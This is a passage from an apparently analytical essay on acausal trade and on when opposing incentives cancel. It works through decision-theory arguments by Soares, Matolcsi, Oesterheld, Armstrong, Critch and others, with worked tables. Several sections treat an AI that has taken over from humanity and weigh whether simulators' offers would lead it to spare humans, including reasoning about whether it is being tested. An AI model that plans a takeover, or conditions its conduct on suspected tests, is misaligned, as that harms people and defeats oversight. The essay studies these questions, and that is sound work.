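Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as uncertain as the simulators. It can't tell which planets, species and programmers are likely to arise in reality, so each detail it sees is as surprising if the world is real as if it is simulated. The factor of 2^(−N) therefore applies to both possibilities and cancels. If half of all civilisations lose control of their AI, and each of the others runs two simulations in which an AI takes over, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation.

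With these numbers the AI should clearly spare the humans. For each real takeover, the simulators give the AI twenty planets, and sparing the humans in the real world means giving up one. If Soares's factor applies to the twenty planets but not to the one, sparing the humans is worthwhile only when 20 × 2^(−N) is greater than 1, so five bits of uncertainty are enough to make the AI refuse.

Other participants tried to settle the question by comparing program lengths. One argued that a program for a simulated AI must be longer than a program for a real AI, because it has to generate the universe and then locate a simulation inside it. Matolcsi answered that both programs have to specify a branch, a planet, a time and a place, whether the planet holds a real Earth or a computer that simulates one. Soares agreed that this would be true if the simulators had only one simulation they could run,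 but he thought that because they have 2^N to choose from, specifying the right one takes N extra bits.

Matolcsi is right that uncertainty shared by both sides drops out. The result depends on how much worse the simulators' guesses are than the frequencies nature produces. Soares stated his worry in those terms elsewhere in the exchange, and he expected the guesses to be far worse. The problem is like reconstructing the state of a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a chamber and has since spread out. You can easily describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but hardly any such arrangement would return to the corner if you ran the laws of physics backwards. Simulators could likewise produce convincing histories while almost never hitting on one that really occurs.

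Suppose nature produces a particular AI with probability 2^(−M) and the simulators pick it with probability 2^(−N). The offer shrinks by a factor of 2^(N−M) relative to what the AI would give up. Matolcsi thinks N and M are equal, so the offer doesn't shrink, while Soares thinks N is much larger. Neither could estimate the gap. They ended by discussing a $100 bet on which of them a panel of judges would agree with.

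In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi no longer gives a probability of being in a simulation, as he did with his figure of 2/3, and asks instead what bet or action is at stake. For example, if you define probabilities by bets on whether a happy planet appears somewhere, you have to say whether the planet would be inside the simulation or outside it. An AI that cares only about planets in the real universe can still evaluate the offer by comparing the twenty planets it would receive with the one it would give up, without deciding how likely it is to be simulated.

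### Cancelling and discounting

Soares's argument gives the AI a reason to refuse, but that reason doesn't depend on mirror worlds. Suppose other simulators would give an AI ten planets for harming the humans. If they are equally unsure which AI they are addressing, the factor of 2^(−N) reduces both offers equally, and the ratio between them stays the same. Both offers shrink relative to the AI's sacrifice in its own world, which the factor doesn't reduce.

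The same can be done with the earlier formula. Let δ be the discount on every world in which a predictor hands out rewards, and leave the world where Omega asks for money at full weight. Paying is better if

(a − b)δR > kc.

When a equals k, as in the mugging, the break-even ratio falls from 1 − c/R to 1 − c/(δR). The table shows how much better paying is than refusing, in dollars per unit of the asking world's weight. A discount of ten bits means δ is 2^(−10), or about 0.001.

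| Discount | Weight of the mirror world relative to Omega's heads world | Reward of $10,000 | Reward of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $9,900 | $9,999,900 |
| None | 0.5 | $4,900 | $4,999,900 |
| None | 1 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Ten bits | 0 | −$90 | $9,666 |
| Ten bits | 0.5 | −$95 | $4,783 |
| Ten bits | 1 | −$100 | −$100 |

With the ordinary reward and a discount of ten bits, the agent refuses even without a mirror world, because the offer is remote. A larger reward at the same weights would change its mind. But when a mirror world of equal weight cancels the offer, making both rewards a thousand times larger doesn't change the agent's decision. So an agent's refusal doesn't by itself show that it thinks the incentives cancel.

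A moderate discount also allows a mirror world with less weight to change the decision. In Nesov's puzzle, a discount of six bits reduces the expected reward from $10,000 to about $156, which is still more than the $100 cost. But the break-even ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.36, so the agent refuses if No-mega has 40% of the weight of Omega's heads world. Beyond about 6.6 bits, the expected reward is less than $100, so the agent refuses even without No-mega.

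Some discounts don't affect whether a trade is worthwhile, because they reduce what an AI expects to give up as much as what it expects to receive. In a version of the planets trade without simulations, survivors use a quantum random process to choose which of 2^100 possible AIs to pay. Each AI then receives a payment in only one in 2^100 of the branches where humanity survives. But if the survivors' choices match the AIs' natural frequencies, each AI also takes over in only one in 2^100 of the branches where humanity fails. The expected payment and the expected loss shrink by the same factor, so ten planets for one is as good a trade as before.

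A discount changes the ratio between an offer and its mirror only if it treats the two differently. If the simulators who reward sparing humans are one bit less uncertain about which AI they are addressing than those who reward harming humans, their offer counts twice as much as its mirror. People descended from a civilisation like ours might well have such an advantage in guessing which AIs could arise on Earth.

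## Worlds in which you make the opposite choice

Even without No-mega, the incentives in acausal trade could cancel if a counterpart of yours always made the opposite choice, so that the total of rewards and losses across all worlds stayed the same whatever you decided.

### A total that no choice can change

One forum writer reached this conclusion from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. All the branches together evolve deterministically, so the laws of physics fix the weight of every branch in advance. Suppose you care about the number of paperclips in the whole multiverse. Agents strike an acausal bargain that yields more paperclips in some branches but not in others, and nothing you do changes the weight of either group. The total is then constant, so every act has the same expected value and trading is pointless. The writer concluded that you should care only about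 your own branch, where your acts still seem to make a difference.

This argument would rule out far more than acausal trade. One reply pointed out that you would also have no reason to pick up a cup, because there will be both branches in which you pick it up and branches in which you leave it on the table. Caring only about your own branch doesn't avoid the problem, because physics also fixes the weights of all the branches that split off from it. But determinism doesn't make all options equally good. A chess program will make only one move, but it finds that move by comparing the positions that different moves would lead to.

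Nesov answered that the alternatives to compare are different descriptions of the whole multiverse, each with its own weights, rather than branches of one multiverse. In the sense that matters for decisions, you are an abstract computation with no location in any branch. Many branches contain instances of it, much as many calculators can carry out the same sum. The multiverse is one in which those instances pay if the computation outputs "pay", and one in which they refuse if it outputs "refuse". Each of these multiverses has a fixed total, but the computation's output determines which one exists.

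Nesov describes acausal trade in the same way. The parties are two computations that reason about each other, and each has an instance that acts causally on its own world. Nesov finds it more practical to start from the instances and treat whatever they know in common about each other as a third computation. Both instances follow this shared computation, as two people might follow an arbitrator's ruling, and it can be much simpler than either party.

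This answer works only if it makes sense to ask what would follow if a computation gave a different output. If the output is "pay", then "refuse" is as impossible as 17 × 19 = 324. Functional decision theory depends on such questions having answers, because it tells an agent to choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. According to *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a guide to evidential cooperation, the theory has no clear formalization, so it is uncertain whether and how the logical link between exact copies extends to near-copies.

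Nesov's answer also assumes that the instances make the same choice. The forum writer asked whether humans have an abstract decision computation at all, since quantum effects make it impossible to predict a person's decision perfectly, even from complete initial conditions. If decisions are unpredictable in this way, some of your counterparts will pay and others will refuse after identical deliberation. Every choice may then occur somewhere, as the objection claims, but some choices may occur more often than others.

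### Copies that slip

Suppose a thousand copies of you consider Omega's request, and a share e of them slip and do the opposite of what they decide. If you decide to pay, 1,000(1 − e) copies pay, and if you decide to refuse, 1,000e copies pay. Deciding to pay therefore adds 1,000(1 − 2e) payers, instead of the 1,000 it would add if nobody slipped, so the incentive is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

The table assumes that Omega's predictions allow for slips, so each additional payer is worth the usual $4,950.

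| Share that slips | Payers if you decide to pay | Payers if you decide to refuse | Gain from deciding to pay | Share of full incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | $4,950,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 990 | 10 | $4,851,000 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 900 | 100 | $3,960,000 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 600 | 400 | $990,000 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | $0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 600 | −$990,000 | −20% |

At e = 0.1, a hundred copies keep the money when you decide to pay, but the incentive still has 80% of its full strength. It vanishes only at e = 0.5. The slips reduce the cost in the same proportion as the reward, because a copy that slips into refusing keeps its $100. So no cost is left over, unlike with an equally weighted No-mega, and deciding to pay is better whenever e is below 0.5.

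When e is 0.5, deliberation has no influence on what the copies do, as would happen if each of them left the matter to a fair quantum coin. They could still raise the number of payers from 500 to 1,000 by all paying instead of using the coin. Above 0.5, the copies usually do the reverse of what they decide, so anyone who knew this should decide to refuse. If the copies are in quantum branches, e is the slipping branches' share of the squared-amplitude weight, not of the number of branches.

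There is less room for slips when you are sure to bear the cost and only the return depends on someone else. In the game with the sealed rooms, pressing the button costs you $1, and you receive $3 if your copy presses. If your copy does the reverse of what you do with probability e, pressing is worth 3(1 − e) − 1 dollars and not pressing is worth 3e. Pressing is better by

3(1 − 2e) − 1,

which is positive only if e is below one third.

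### Evidence about similar agents

Most agents elsewhere in a large universe would not be copies of you, but some might reason about such problems similarly. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that if you take these agents' values into account, they are more likely to take yours into account. This is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which your choice is evidence about what the others choose.

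Oesterheld illustrates it with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and reply without consulting one another. Each can cooperate, which earns each of the other 19 players $2, or defect, which earns the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Whatever the others do, you get $5 more by defecting. But suppose the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by r if you cooperate. You can then expect 38r dollars more from them if you cooperate, which exceeds the $5 from defecting if r is above 5/38, or about 0.13.

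The more players there are, the weaker the correlation can be and still give us reason to cooperate. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of the agents in the multiverse don't correlate with us at all. If a billion agents remain, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the open box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the closed box holds either ten doses or none. Taking only the closed box is evidence that you and similar agents who face such boxes will each get ten doses. The existence of these agents therefore raises the stakes for an altruist who follows evidential decision theory, but not for one who follows causal decision theory, since the altruist's choice has no effect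 on what the other agents choose.

Treutlein gives a general formula. He sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances, and assumes that the value an agent sees in the world is a sum of what each agent contributes. For an agent of type t, the expected value of an act a is then

EU(a) = u(a) + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′, a′ | t, a) × u(t′, a′).

Here n is the number of agents, u(a) is the value to the agent of its own act a, and u(t′, a′) is the value to it of an agent of type t′ taking act a′. P(t′, a′ | t, a) is the probability that a given other agent is of type t′ and takes act a′, given that this agent is of type t and takes act a. The sum runs over all types and acts.

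Correlations enter through the a in that probability. If the other agents' acts are independent of yours, the probabilities are the same whatever you do. The second term then drops out of the comparison, and you do best to pursue your own values where you are. Treutlein proves that without correlations, even agents who treat their own acts as evidence do this.

One of his examples has two equally common types of agent. A cooperative agent produces 2 units of value for its own type and 2 for the other type, while a selfish agent produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Agents of the same type always act alike, and e is the probability that the other type does the reverse of what yours does. With only one other player, selfishness is better even if e is zero, since it is worth 4.5 and cooperating is worth 4. With ten others, cooperating is worth 12 + 10(1 − e) and selfishness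 is worth 18 + 10e, so cooperating is better if e is below 0.2. Adding more players raises this limit towards 0.25 but never beyond it.

The incentive disappears well before e reaches 0.5 because about half of the others are of your own type. If you cooperate, so do they, and each of them then produces 2 units for you instead of 3. Your correlation with the other type has to make up for that loss, so the outcome depends on how strongly you correlate with agents who have different values, compared with agents who share yours.

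Oesterheld is sceptical that we correlate only with near-copies, because agents with all kinds of values can use the same decision theory. If we did, there would be little to trade, since near-copies would mostly share our values. Another forum writer, comparing people with different moral priorities, guesses that your choice is at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share yours. If the figure is exactly 10% and the two groups are equally large, cooperating is worthwhile only if you gain more than ten times as much from each cooperator in the other group as you lose from each in your own.

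### Agents that do the opposite

Some agents might be less likely to cooperate if you cooperate. Treutlein notes in a footnote that cooperators may regard their own cooperation as evidence that agents outside their group will be uncooperative. In his formula, such agents reduce the value of cooperating.

Suppose that cooperating costs you c and that each cooperator elsewhere is worth g to you. If you cooperate, N₊ agents become more likely to do so by an amount r, and N₋ agents become less likely by the same amount. Cooperating is then better by

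(N₊ − N₋)rg − c.

With the amounts in Oesterheld's game and an r of 0.01, you should cooperate if the positively correlated agents outnumber the negatively correlated ones by more than 250. If there are a million of each, their effects cancel and leave only the $5 cost. If there are a million positively correlated agents and 999,000 negatively correlated ones, cooperating is better by $15.

The fixed-total objection requires every agent that would follow you in either direction to be balanced by a counterpart that would switch to paying if you switched to refusing. An agent that refuses when you pay isn't necessarily such a counterpart. For example, a copy of you that errs one time in ten may refuse when you pay, but it is still much more likely to pay if you decide to pay than if you decide to refuse, so its choice correlates positively with yours.

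Oesterheld thinks that agents whose choices are negatively correlated with yours are rare. Suppose you believe that 0.1% of the agents who have thought about this kind of cooperation choose it, and you then learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would probably raise your estimate for the others slightly, whereas if their choices were negatively correlated, you would have to lower it. An agent could run a decision procedure like yours and invert the result, but Oesterheld doesn't expect evolution to produce many such agents.

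Oesterheld also doubts that agents could profit by making themselves negatively correlated with others, so that they defect while everyone else cooperates. An agent that rebuilt itself to do the opposite of what others do would have to find out what they do and cooperate whenever they defected. If it wasn't correlated with them to begin with, it could defect without rebuilding itself. If it was positively correlated with them, its decision to rebuild itself would be evidence that they were doing the same. He compares the plan to promising to output the hundredth digit of π and then answering 6 in the hope of making that digit a 6.

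The argument from evolution doesn't extend to artificial minds that evolution didn't shape. A forum writer suggested that a large share of digital minds might correlate negatively with us, but later conceded that there was no argument for expecting more of these than of positively correlated ones. Treutlein's model can't settle this, because he takes the correlations as given and leaves open how to establish that two agents' decisions depend on each other. In his two-type example with ten others, universal cooperation and universal selfishness are both stable, but under different assumptions about what changing one's action would be evidence for.

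There is, however, a mathematical limit on negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always act alike, so three agents cannot all be opposites of one another. Write 1 for an agent that cooperates and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance of two agents, which measures how far their choices vary together, lies between −1/4 and 1/4. But as Oesterheld notes, the average covariance over all pairs among n agents can't be lower than

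−1/(4(n − 1)).

In a large group, agents' choices can't be as negatively correlated on average as they can be positively correlated. This is because the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, and it equals the sum of the agents' own variances and all their covariances. Among 1,001 agents, the average covariance can be as high as 0.25 but no lower than −0.00025. Oesterheld takes this as a tentative reason to act as though positive correlations dominate, since your choice would otherwise be evidence of very little. He adds that the argument may depend on how likely you think the various degrees of correlation are.

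If the total never changes, its variance is zero, which is the most negative case the limit allows. This would happen in a version of Oesterheld's game with 1,000 players in two camps of 500, where everyone in a camp acts alike and the camps always do opposite things, so there are always 500 cooperators. If you cooperate, so do the 499 others in your camp, but the 500 in the other camp don't.

Now suppose that the camps have 530 and 470 members, and that you are equally likely to be any of the players and have no idea which camp will cooperate. You have a 53% chance of being in the larger camp, where your cooperating means 59 more cooperators among the others than your defecting would, and a 47% chance of being in the smaller one, where it means 61 fewer. The expected gain is 2.6 cooperators, worth $5.20 to you, slightly more than the $5 you give up. With a billion players, the larger camp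 needs a lead of only about 60,000, or 0.006% of the total. But if you have good evidence that you are in the smaller camp, you should defect.

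## Why anyone would make the offer: motives, opposed values and competing bids

Nesov's puzzle doesn't explain why Omega would give $10,000 to people who would pay it $100. Omega loses $4,950 on average for each payer it meets. No-mega's reward for refusers is just as unexplained. This helps make the two predictors seem equally likely, because a reader who accepts Omega without a motive has no grounds for requiring one of No-mega.

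A partner in an acausal trade rewards you for an act because it values the act more than the reward it gives up. How likely a mirror offer is therefore depends on who would make it and what they would gain.

Suppose you could build a monument with resources you would rather keep, and a distant party rewards agents who build one. A mirror offer would reward agents who don't. Whoever makes the mirror offer gives up resources, and all they can get in return is that you don't build the monument. Someone who doesn't care about monuments would gain nothing from this, so whoever makes the offer must be worse off if you build one.

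Anyone who rewards you for not building a monument must also think that you would otherwise build one. You wouldn't build one without a reward, because building uses some of your resources. An opponent of monuments therefore has a reason to reward you only if it expects someone else to offer you enough to build one.

The opponent also has to decide which refusers to pay. If it pays everyone who doesn't build, it wastes most of its money on agents who would not have built anyway. If it pays only those who would have built a monument without its offer, other agents have a reason to become would-be builders so they can collect the reward. Your partner doesn't have this problem, because it gets a monument for every reward it pays.

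Finally, the payer needs you to take its offer into account. Armstrong points out that distant agents know nothing about you in particular, and that you can't tell them you exist. At best they have a statistical picture of the kinds of agents the universe contains, so an unusual agent can expect little from acausal trade. The same is true of a payer with an unusual hatred of monuments. If you can't work out that such a payer is likely to exist, its rewards can't influence you. A trader would then have no reason to give them, whereas No-mega can reward refusers whether or not they have ever thought of it.

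Agents with opposed values are the most obvious candidates to reward refusal. A rival of your partner might also do so to make your partner's trades fail. Even someone who loves monuments might reward you for not building one, if they care about the average quality of monuments and expect yours to be ugly. Armstrong notes that trading with agents who care about averages is almost impossible, because extra copies of what they want can make things worse by their standards.

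### Competing bids

Suppose an act would leave you 1 unit worse off. A partner with weight 0.3 offers 10 units for the act, and an opponent with weight 0.2 offers 6 for refusing. The partner's offer is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to you, and the opponent's is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The net reward for acting is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is more than the 1 unit you would lose, so you should act. The table shows what happens if the opponent offers other amounts.

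| Opponent's offer | Net reward for acting | Gain after the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

If the opponent offers 10, the same as the partner, you are indifferent, because the partner's greater weight just offsets what you give up. To make you refuse, the opponent has to offer more than the partner.

The partner may respond by raising its own offer. Suppose neither will offer more than 12. If the opponent offers 12, the partner can still win by offering slightly more than 11.33, since 0.3 × 11.33 − 0.2 × 12 = 1. Without an opponent, an offer just above 3.33 would have been enough. The opponent's failed bid therefore more than triples the offer the partner needs to make, and you gain about 2.4 instead of almost nothing.

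If the two had equal weights and equal limits, their bids would cancel and you would refuse because of the cost. The opponent would then be paying you 12 to refrain from something you would not have done if neither had made an offer. The opponent would do better to give the partner part of that 12 to withdraw, since you would then refuse without being paid.

An act can also lose to a competing bid even if nobody objects to it. Soares makes this point about the hope that friendly civilisations elsewhere would offer an AI something in return for leaving humanity a star system. The AI could have many other offers for the same star, and he asks why the bidders would choose humans rather than giant gold obelisks. He adds that civilisations that want flourishing life can get it with fewer resources in worlds where an AI already shares that aim.

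For example, suppose offers for sparing humans are worth 3 to the AI, offers for covering the same star system with obelisks are worth 4, and the AI loses 1 by using the system either way. It gains a net 2 by sparing the humans and a net 3 by building the obelisks, so it builds the obelisks, even though the obelisk lovers have nothing against humans.

This differs from cancelling because the AI could accept both offers if the obelisks fitted on an uninhabited planet. Armstrong's ideal trade is between an agent that likes staples and one that likes green objects, who agree to make green staples. No such compromise is possible when an offer requires making no staples at all.

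### How common opposed values are

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. Armstrong calls two utility functions opposed if an agent with either one would rather have a trading partner pursue nothing than pursue a mixture of the two. For example, an agent that wants more green objects is opposed to one that wants fewer, but only competes for materials with one that wants more blue objects.

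At least one of two opposed utility functions must have what Armstrong calls a negative side, meaning that someone with no causal contact with the agent could lower its value. If an agent wants only to maximise the number of staples in the universe, building a monument can't reduce that number unless you would otherwise have made staples, so the agent has no reason to offer you anything for refusing to build it. Armstrong's more realistic example is two agents with different ideas of human flourishing, one of which includes what the other agent would call suffering.

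If you weighted utility functions by the length of their descriptions, each would get about the same weight as its opposite, because you can reverse a utility function by adding a minus sign. But the agents that make offers were produced by some process and then acquired enough resources to have something to offer, so they are not a random sample of utility functions. A forum writer argues that beings who want human misery more than we want to avoid it are easy to bring up in a debate but unlikely to exist, because evolution tends to produce similar values. Someone replied that this argument doesn't apply to beings that didn't evolve, especially in worlds where logic is different.

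Opponents may also offer less than you would expect from their numbers, because of an effect that Armstrong calls double decrease. In his example, two agents can each raise the other's utility, but each further increase reduces the giver's own utility by more than the last. An agent that has already given x loses utility at a rate of x per additional unit. If both agents are certain to exist, each gives 1 and receives 1, losing ½ by giving, for a net gain of ½.

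Now suppose that each agent thinks the other exists with probability only q. It stops giving when the loss from giving another unit reaches q, so it gives q units and loses q²/2 in total. In return it has a chance q of receiving q units, so it expects to receive q² and to gain q²/2 overall. When q halves, the amount it expects to receive falls to a quarter, because the other agent is half as likely to exist and gives half as much if it does.

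We can also treat q as the chance that the other side understands the deal and keeps to it. Suppose that you and a supporter of some act each put this chance at 0.6, and that you and an opponent, who thinks very differently from you, each put it at 0.3. The expected incentive is then 0.36 from the supporter and 0.09 from the opponent, so halving the chance cuts the incentive to a quarter.

### Deals made before anyone exists

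Double decrease doesn't occur if the parties can make their deal before any of them exist. Armstrong compares such deals to insurance that always arrives too late, and he sets them aside at the start of his series. But he says allowing them could radically change acausal trade, perhaps reducing it to maximising a single utility function drawn from the universal prior.

Armstrong returns to the idea in a later post of the series, where disembodied representatives of each utility function negotiate before the universe begins. He prefers to weight each utility function by the probability that its holder will exist, because if the representatives agreed to equal weights, an agent with almost no chance of existing would have as much influence as one certain to exist, and would suddenly lose all of it when its chance reached zero.

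If we extend this to every possible agent, everyone maximises

U = Σ w(u) × u,

where w(u) is the weight of utility function u. Now suppose that every utility function has an opposite, −u, with the same weight. Each pair then contributes w(u) × u − w(u) × u = 0, so U is zero for every outcome. An agent bound by this deal would have no reason to prefer any act to any other.

This result is more extreme than the one for Omega and No-mega, where the rewards cancel but the $100 cost still gives you a reason to refuse. Here the cost cancels too, because for every agent that wants you to keep your $100, another wants you to lose it. You would have no reason to pursue your own values either.

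Armstrong comes closest to this conclusion in his discussion of opposed utility functions, but he doesn't draw it. He says that opposed values make trade harder, and that agents with such values may find that others offer only to refrain from pursuing the opposite.

The result is less extreme if only agents that actually exist can take part. Armstrong models this by giving your own utility function full weight, since you know you exist, and weighting the others by their probability of existing. If the others come in equally likely opposite pairs, they still cancel, and you act on your own values as if there were nobody to trade with. If one side of a pair is more likely, only the difference counts. For example, if u has a weight of 0.3 and its opposite has 0.2, you treat them as a single utility function u with a weight of 0.1.

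### Simulators that reward mercy

The question of motives also arises for simulators who might be testing an AI. Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that surrounds the sun with a shell to collect its energy. It would give up only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that energy by leaving a hole so that sunlight could reach Earth, but Yudkowsky argues that even so small a loss gives us little reason to expect mercy. The post *Alignment by default* suggests in response that the AI would put a higher probability than that on being in a simulation built to test whether it spares its creators. If so, leaving the hole would be worth the loss.

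A commenter objected that the simulators might instead be testing whether the AI is willing to kill its creators, how well it designs the shell, or how well it pursues its own goals. The AI would spare humanity only if the tests that reward mercy were together more probable than the tests that reward acts fatal to humans. The author replied that nobody would run a simulation for the exact opposite purpose, so in almost every other test the deaths would be an unintended by-product. The commenter answered that you can tell a plausible story for any purpose, such as a more powerful AI looking for the best way to get rid of humanity, or a company choosing the AI for a video game.

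The tests the commenter lists don't all give the AI equally strong reasons to kill. Suppose a test rewards the AI in proportion to the energy it collects. Sparing humans would then reduce its reward by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even if the AI were certain it was in such a test, it would lose no larger a share than in reality. But the commenter's stories are about competitions in which only the best performer wins. In a close competition, the AI could lose the whole prize by collecting slightly less energy.

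A test that rewards killing as such does mirror a test of mercy. Suppose that passing either test is worth as much to the AI as its entire income, and that the test of mercy has a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. That is a thousand times the fraction of its income that the AI gives up by leaving the hole, in line with the author's guess of a few orders of magnitude. The AI should then spare humanity unless tests that reward killing are at least 99.9% as probable. Because sparing humanity takes so little of the AI's income, its choice depends almost entirely on which kind of test is more probable.

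AI developers have an obvious reason to test for mercy. The commenter's hostile AI shows that an AI could also have a reason to test for killing, even if it didn't hate humans, because they were in its way. These motives are not exact counterparts, so symmetry doesn't justify giving them equal weight. The author ended up "approximately completely unsure" what the AI would do, and claimed only that this was better than near-certain doom.

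Tom Davidson suggests another motive in his post *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*. Our world seems close to the time when civilisations can first lock in deals, which is the period that acausal traders would most want to simulate. Others might simulate it for entertainment or social science, but their simulations would also show who gains power after advanced AI arrives, what those people or machines value and whether they are willing to trade. Davidson expects the simulators to sell this information to traders, who would then run fewer simulations of their own.

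On this account, a simulation can affect what you are offered even if the simulator has no view about mercy, because the offers depend on what the traders who buy the information want. If more of these traders want humans to survive than want humans dead, the offers will favour mercy, even if every simulation was made for entertainment.

One commenter doubted that people would sell the information just because it was useful to someone. Another pointed out that entertainers might rerun an event ten times and keep the most entertaining version, which would make their simulations less informative about real civilisations. Wei Dai objected that we can't be confident acausal trade happens at all, since nobody has a decision theory free of serious flaws. He also argued that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to simulate a sample and base their offers on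 averages. A civilisation could then benefit from others' generosity without contributing anything, and trade might collapse if many did so.

Someone replying to Dai pointed out that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Traders could reward only civilisations they see rewarding others, although the person replying wasn't sure that traders would reach this arrangement. Free-riding would weaken offers to reward refusal as well as offers to reward action, since an opponent that relies on other opponents to provide the rewards has no reason to provide any itself.

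### Threats and their reversals

In 2010, Roko Mijic posted a scenario on LessWrong that is now known as Roko's basilisk. In it, an otherwise benevolent future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. The threat is supposed to make people help now. Other users responded by imagining a rival superintelligence whose goal is to stop the basilisk, and one can equally well imagine an AI that punishes everyone who did help.

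As with rewards, the two threats cancel if they have equal weight and the punishments are equally bad, so you can save the effort of helping.

An AI whose goals differ from the basilisk's has a motive to make the reversed threat, because it might lose its chance to exist, or much of its influence, if people built the basilisk first. Carrying out a threat requires a separate motive. Yudkowsky objected that once the AI exists, it has no incentive to punish anyone, because punishing people can't change whether they helped.

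Threats differ from offers because a threatener has to follow through when it doesn't get what it wants, whereas a trading partner follows through when it does. Suppose that your help is worth 5 to the AI and that it would lose 1 by either punishing or rewarding you. If you give in to threats, it gains 5 by threatening you. If you always ignore them, it loses 1 by carrying out the threat, so an AI that can predict this has no reason to threaten you. If it offers you a reward instead, it gains 4 when you accept and loses nothing when you refuse.

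A policy of ignoring threats therefore protects you even if the basilisk has much more weight than its reversal. Soares defends this policy for agents that base their choices on how others predict them. He argues that a threat could influence such an agent only if the threatener would carry it out even knowing that it doesn't work. He strongly suspects that the agent should refuse even then, because giving in would encourage others to become threateners of this kind.

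If some beings punish people whether or not they gain by it, the weights matter again. Such a being has no more motive than No-mega, so its motives give you no reason to think it more likely than its reverse. Distant punishments must also be able to hurt you. Armstrong notes that extortion works only on agents whose utility functions have a negative side.

### Shared norms instead of single deals

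Most of these examples involve one or two identifiable parties, but real acausal traders might not be able to single anyone out. The LessWrong post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* calls the usual picture of two agents modelling each other seriously misleading. You can know only what you can deduce about a distant trading partner from your general model of the universe, and there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe.

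Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about when acausal cooperation is feasible, argues in *Acausal normalcy* that making deals with one civilisation at a time is inefficient. He argues that a civilisation should instead work out what the whole population of acausal traders would value and provide that, so that many of them reward it at once. He thinks civilisations can do this by reasoning about one another, which takes much less computation than simulating one another.

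When many small offers are added together, you don't need to identify any particular bidder. Suppose an act loses you 1 unit of value, and a thousand civilisations each make an offer worth 0.01 to you. If 600 of them want the act and 400 oppose it, the net reward is 6 − 4 = 2 and you should act, even though each offer makes up only a hundredth of your loss. If the split is 550 to 450, the net reward is 1 and you are indifferent. A few eccentric bidders on either side barely change the net reward.

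Critch also thinks that acausal traders can agree on norms and refuse to take part in certain kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose an embargo. He thinks the norms most likely to be widely shared are about respecting boundaries, such as asking for someone's consent before entering their home. The same norm would require a civilisation to get our consent before visiting Earth.

A norm of this kind would have an equally strong mirror only if about as many civilisations favoured entering without consent. Critch gives a reason to expect an imbalance in a related case. Most species that exist do so partly because they want to, so few would support a norm that they shouldn't exist. This selection effect would make the norm against existing much less common than its opposite, even if their descriptions were about equally long.

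Wei Dai asked why acausal traders would settle on norms at all. Each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. A comment on the post used evidential cooperation to reach a similar idea, suggesting that there is a single best compromise morality. On this view, your own values should have only a minor influence on what you do, because they are one sample among countless others. A single compromise morality would bring back the universal utility function, so opposite values might again cancel.

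Critch replied that merging is risky and needs rules of its own. The parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utility functions, and they need protection against anyone who exaggerates their preferences to gain a larger share. He therefore regards rules about boundaries as more basic than any merged utility function.

Dai's other worry was that most acausal traders might be AIs civilisations created by accident, with goals nobody intended. Such AIs would probably still want to survive, since an AI that didn't would be unlikely to last long enough to trade. But that gives them no particular reason to want humans, or anyone else, to be left in peace, so the balance of offers for and against mercy would depend on their other goals.

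## Very large rewards and the comparison with Pascal's wager

The objection about opposite rewards resembles a much older objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that it is rational to believe in God even if you can't tell whether God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* restates his argument as a calculation. If God exists, believers receive an infinite reward, and every other outcome has a finite value. Let p be your probability that God exists, and f the value to you of believing in a God who doesn't. Believing is then worth

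∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞,

while not believing is worth only a finite amount. You should therefore believe however small p is, as long as it is above zero.

The many-gods objection is that Pascal overlooks other gods who might exist. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. In 1966 James Cargile showed how easy it is to multiply the candidates by imagining, for every real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. According to *Betting against Pascal's Wager* (1994), the only successful traditional objection is that Pascal assumes a particular theology without justifying it.

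If all the candidates reward some kind of religious belief, you might still have reason to believe in one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* answers this reply with a god who rewards people for not believing. The example comes from *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God* (Martin 1983), which calls this god the Perverse Master. He gives infinite bliss to people who believe in no supernatural being, and infinite torment to everyone else, including people who believe in him. Martin compares the options as follows, where y and z are finite and positive.

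| | God exists (probability p₁) | The Perverse Master exists (p₂) | Neither exists (p₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | ∞ | −∞ | −z |
| Believe in neither | −∞ | ∞ | y |

Martin lets the infinite values in each row cancel. Believing in God is then worth −z × p₃ and believing in neither is worth y × p₃, so you shouldn't believe. The rewards also cancel with Omega and a coin-tossing No-mega of equal weight, so the choice depends only on the cost.

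### How far the parallel goes

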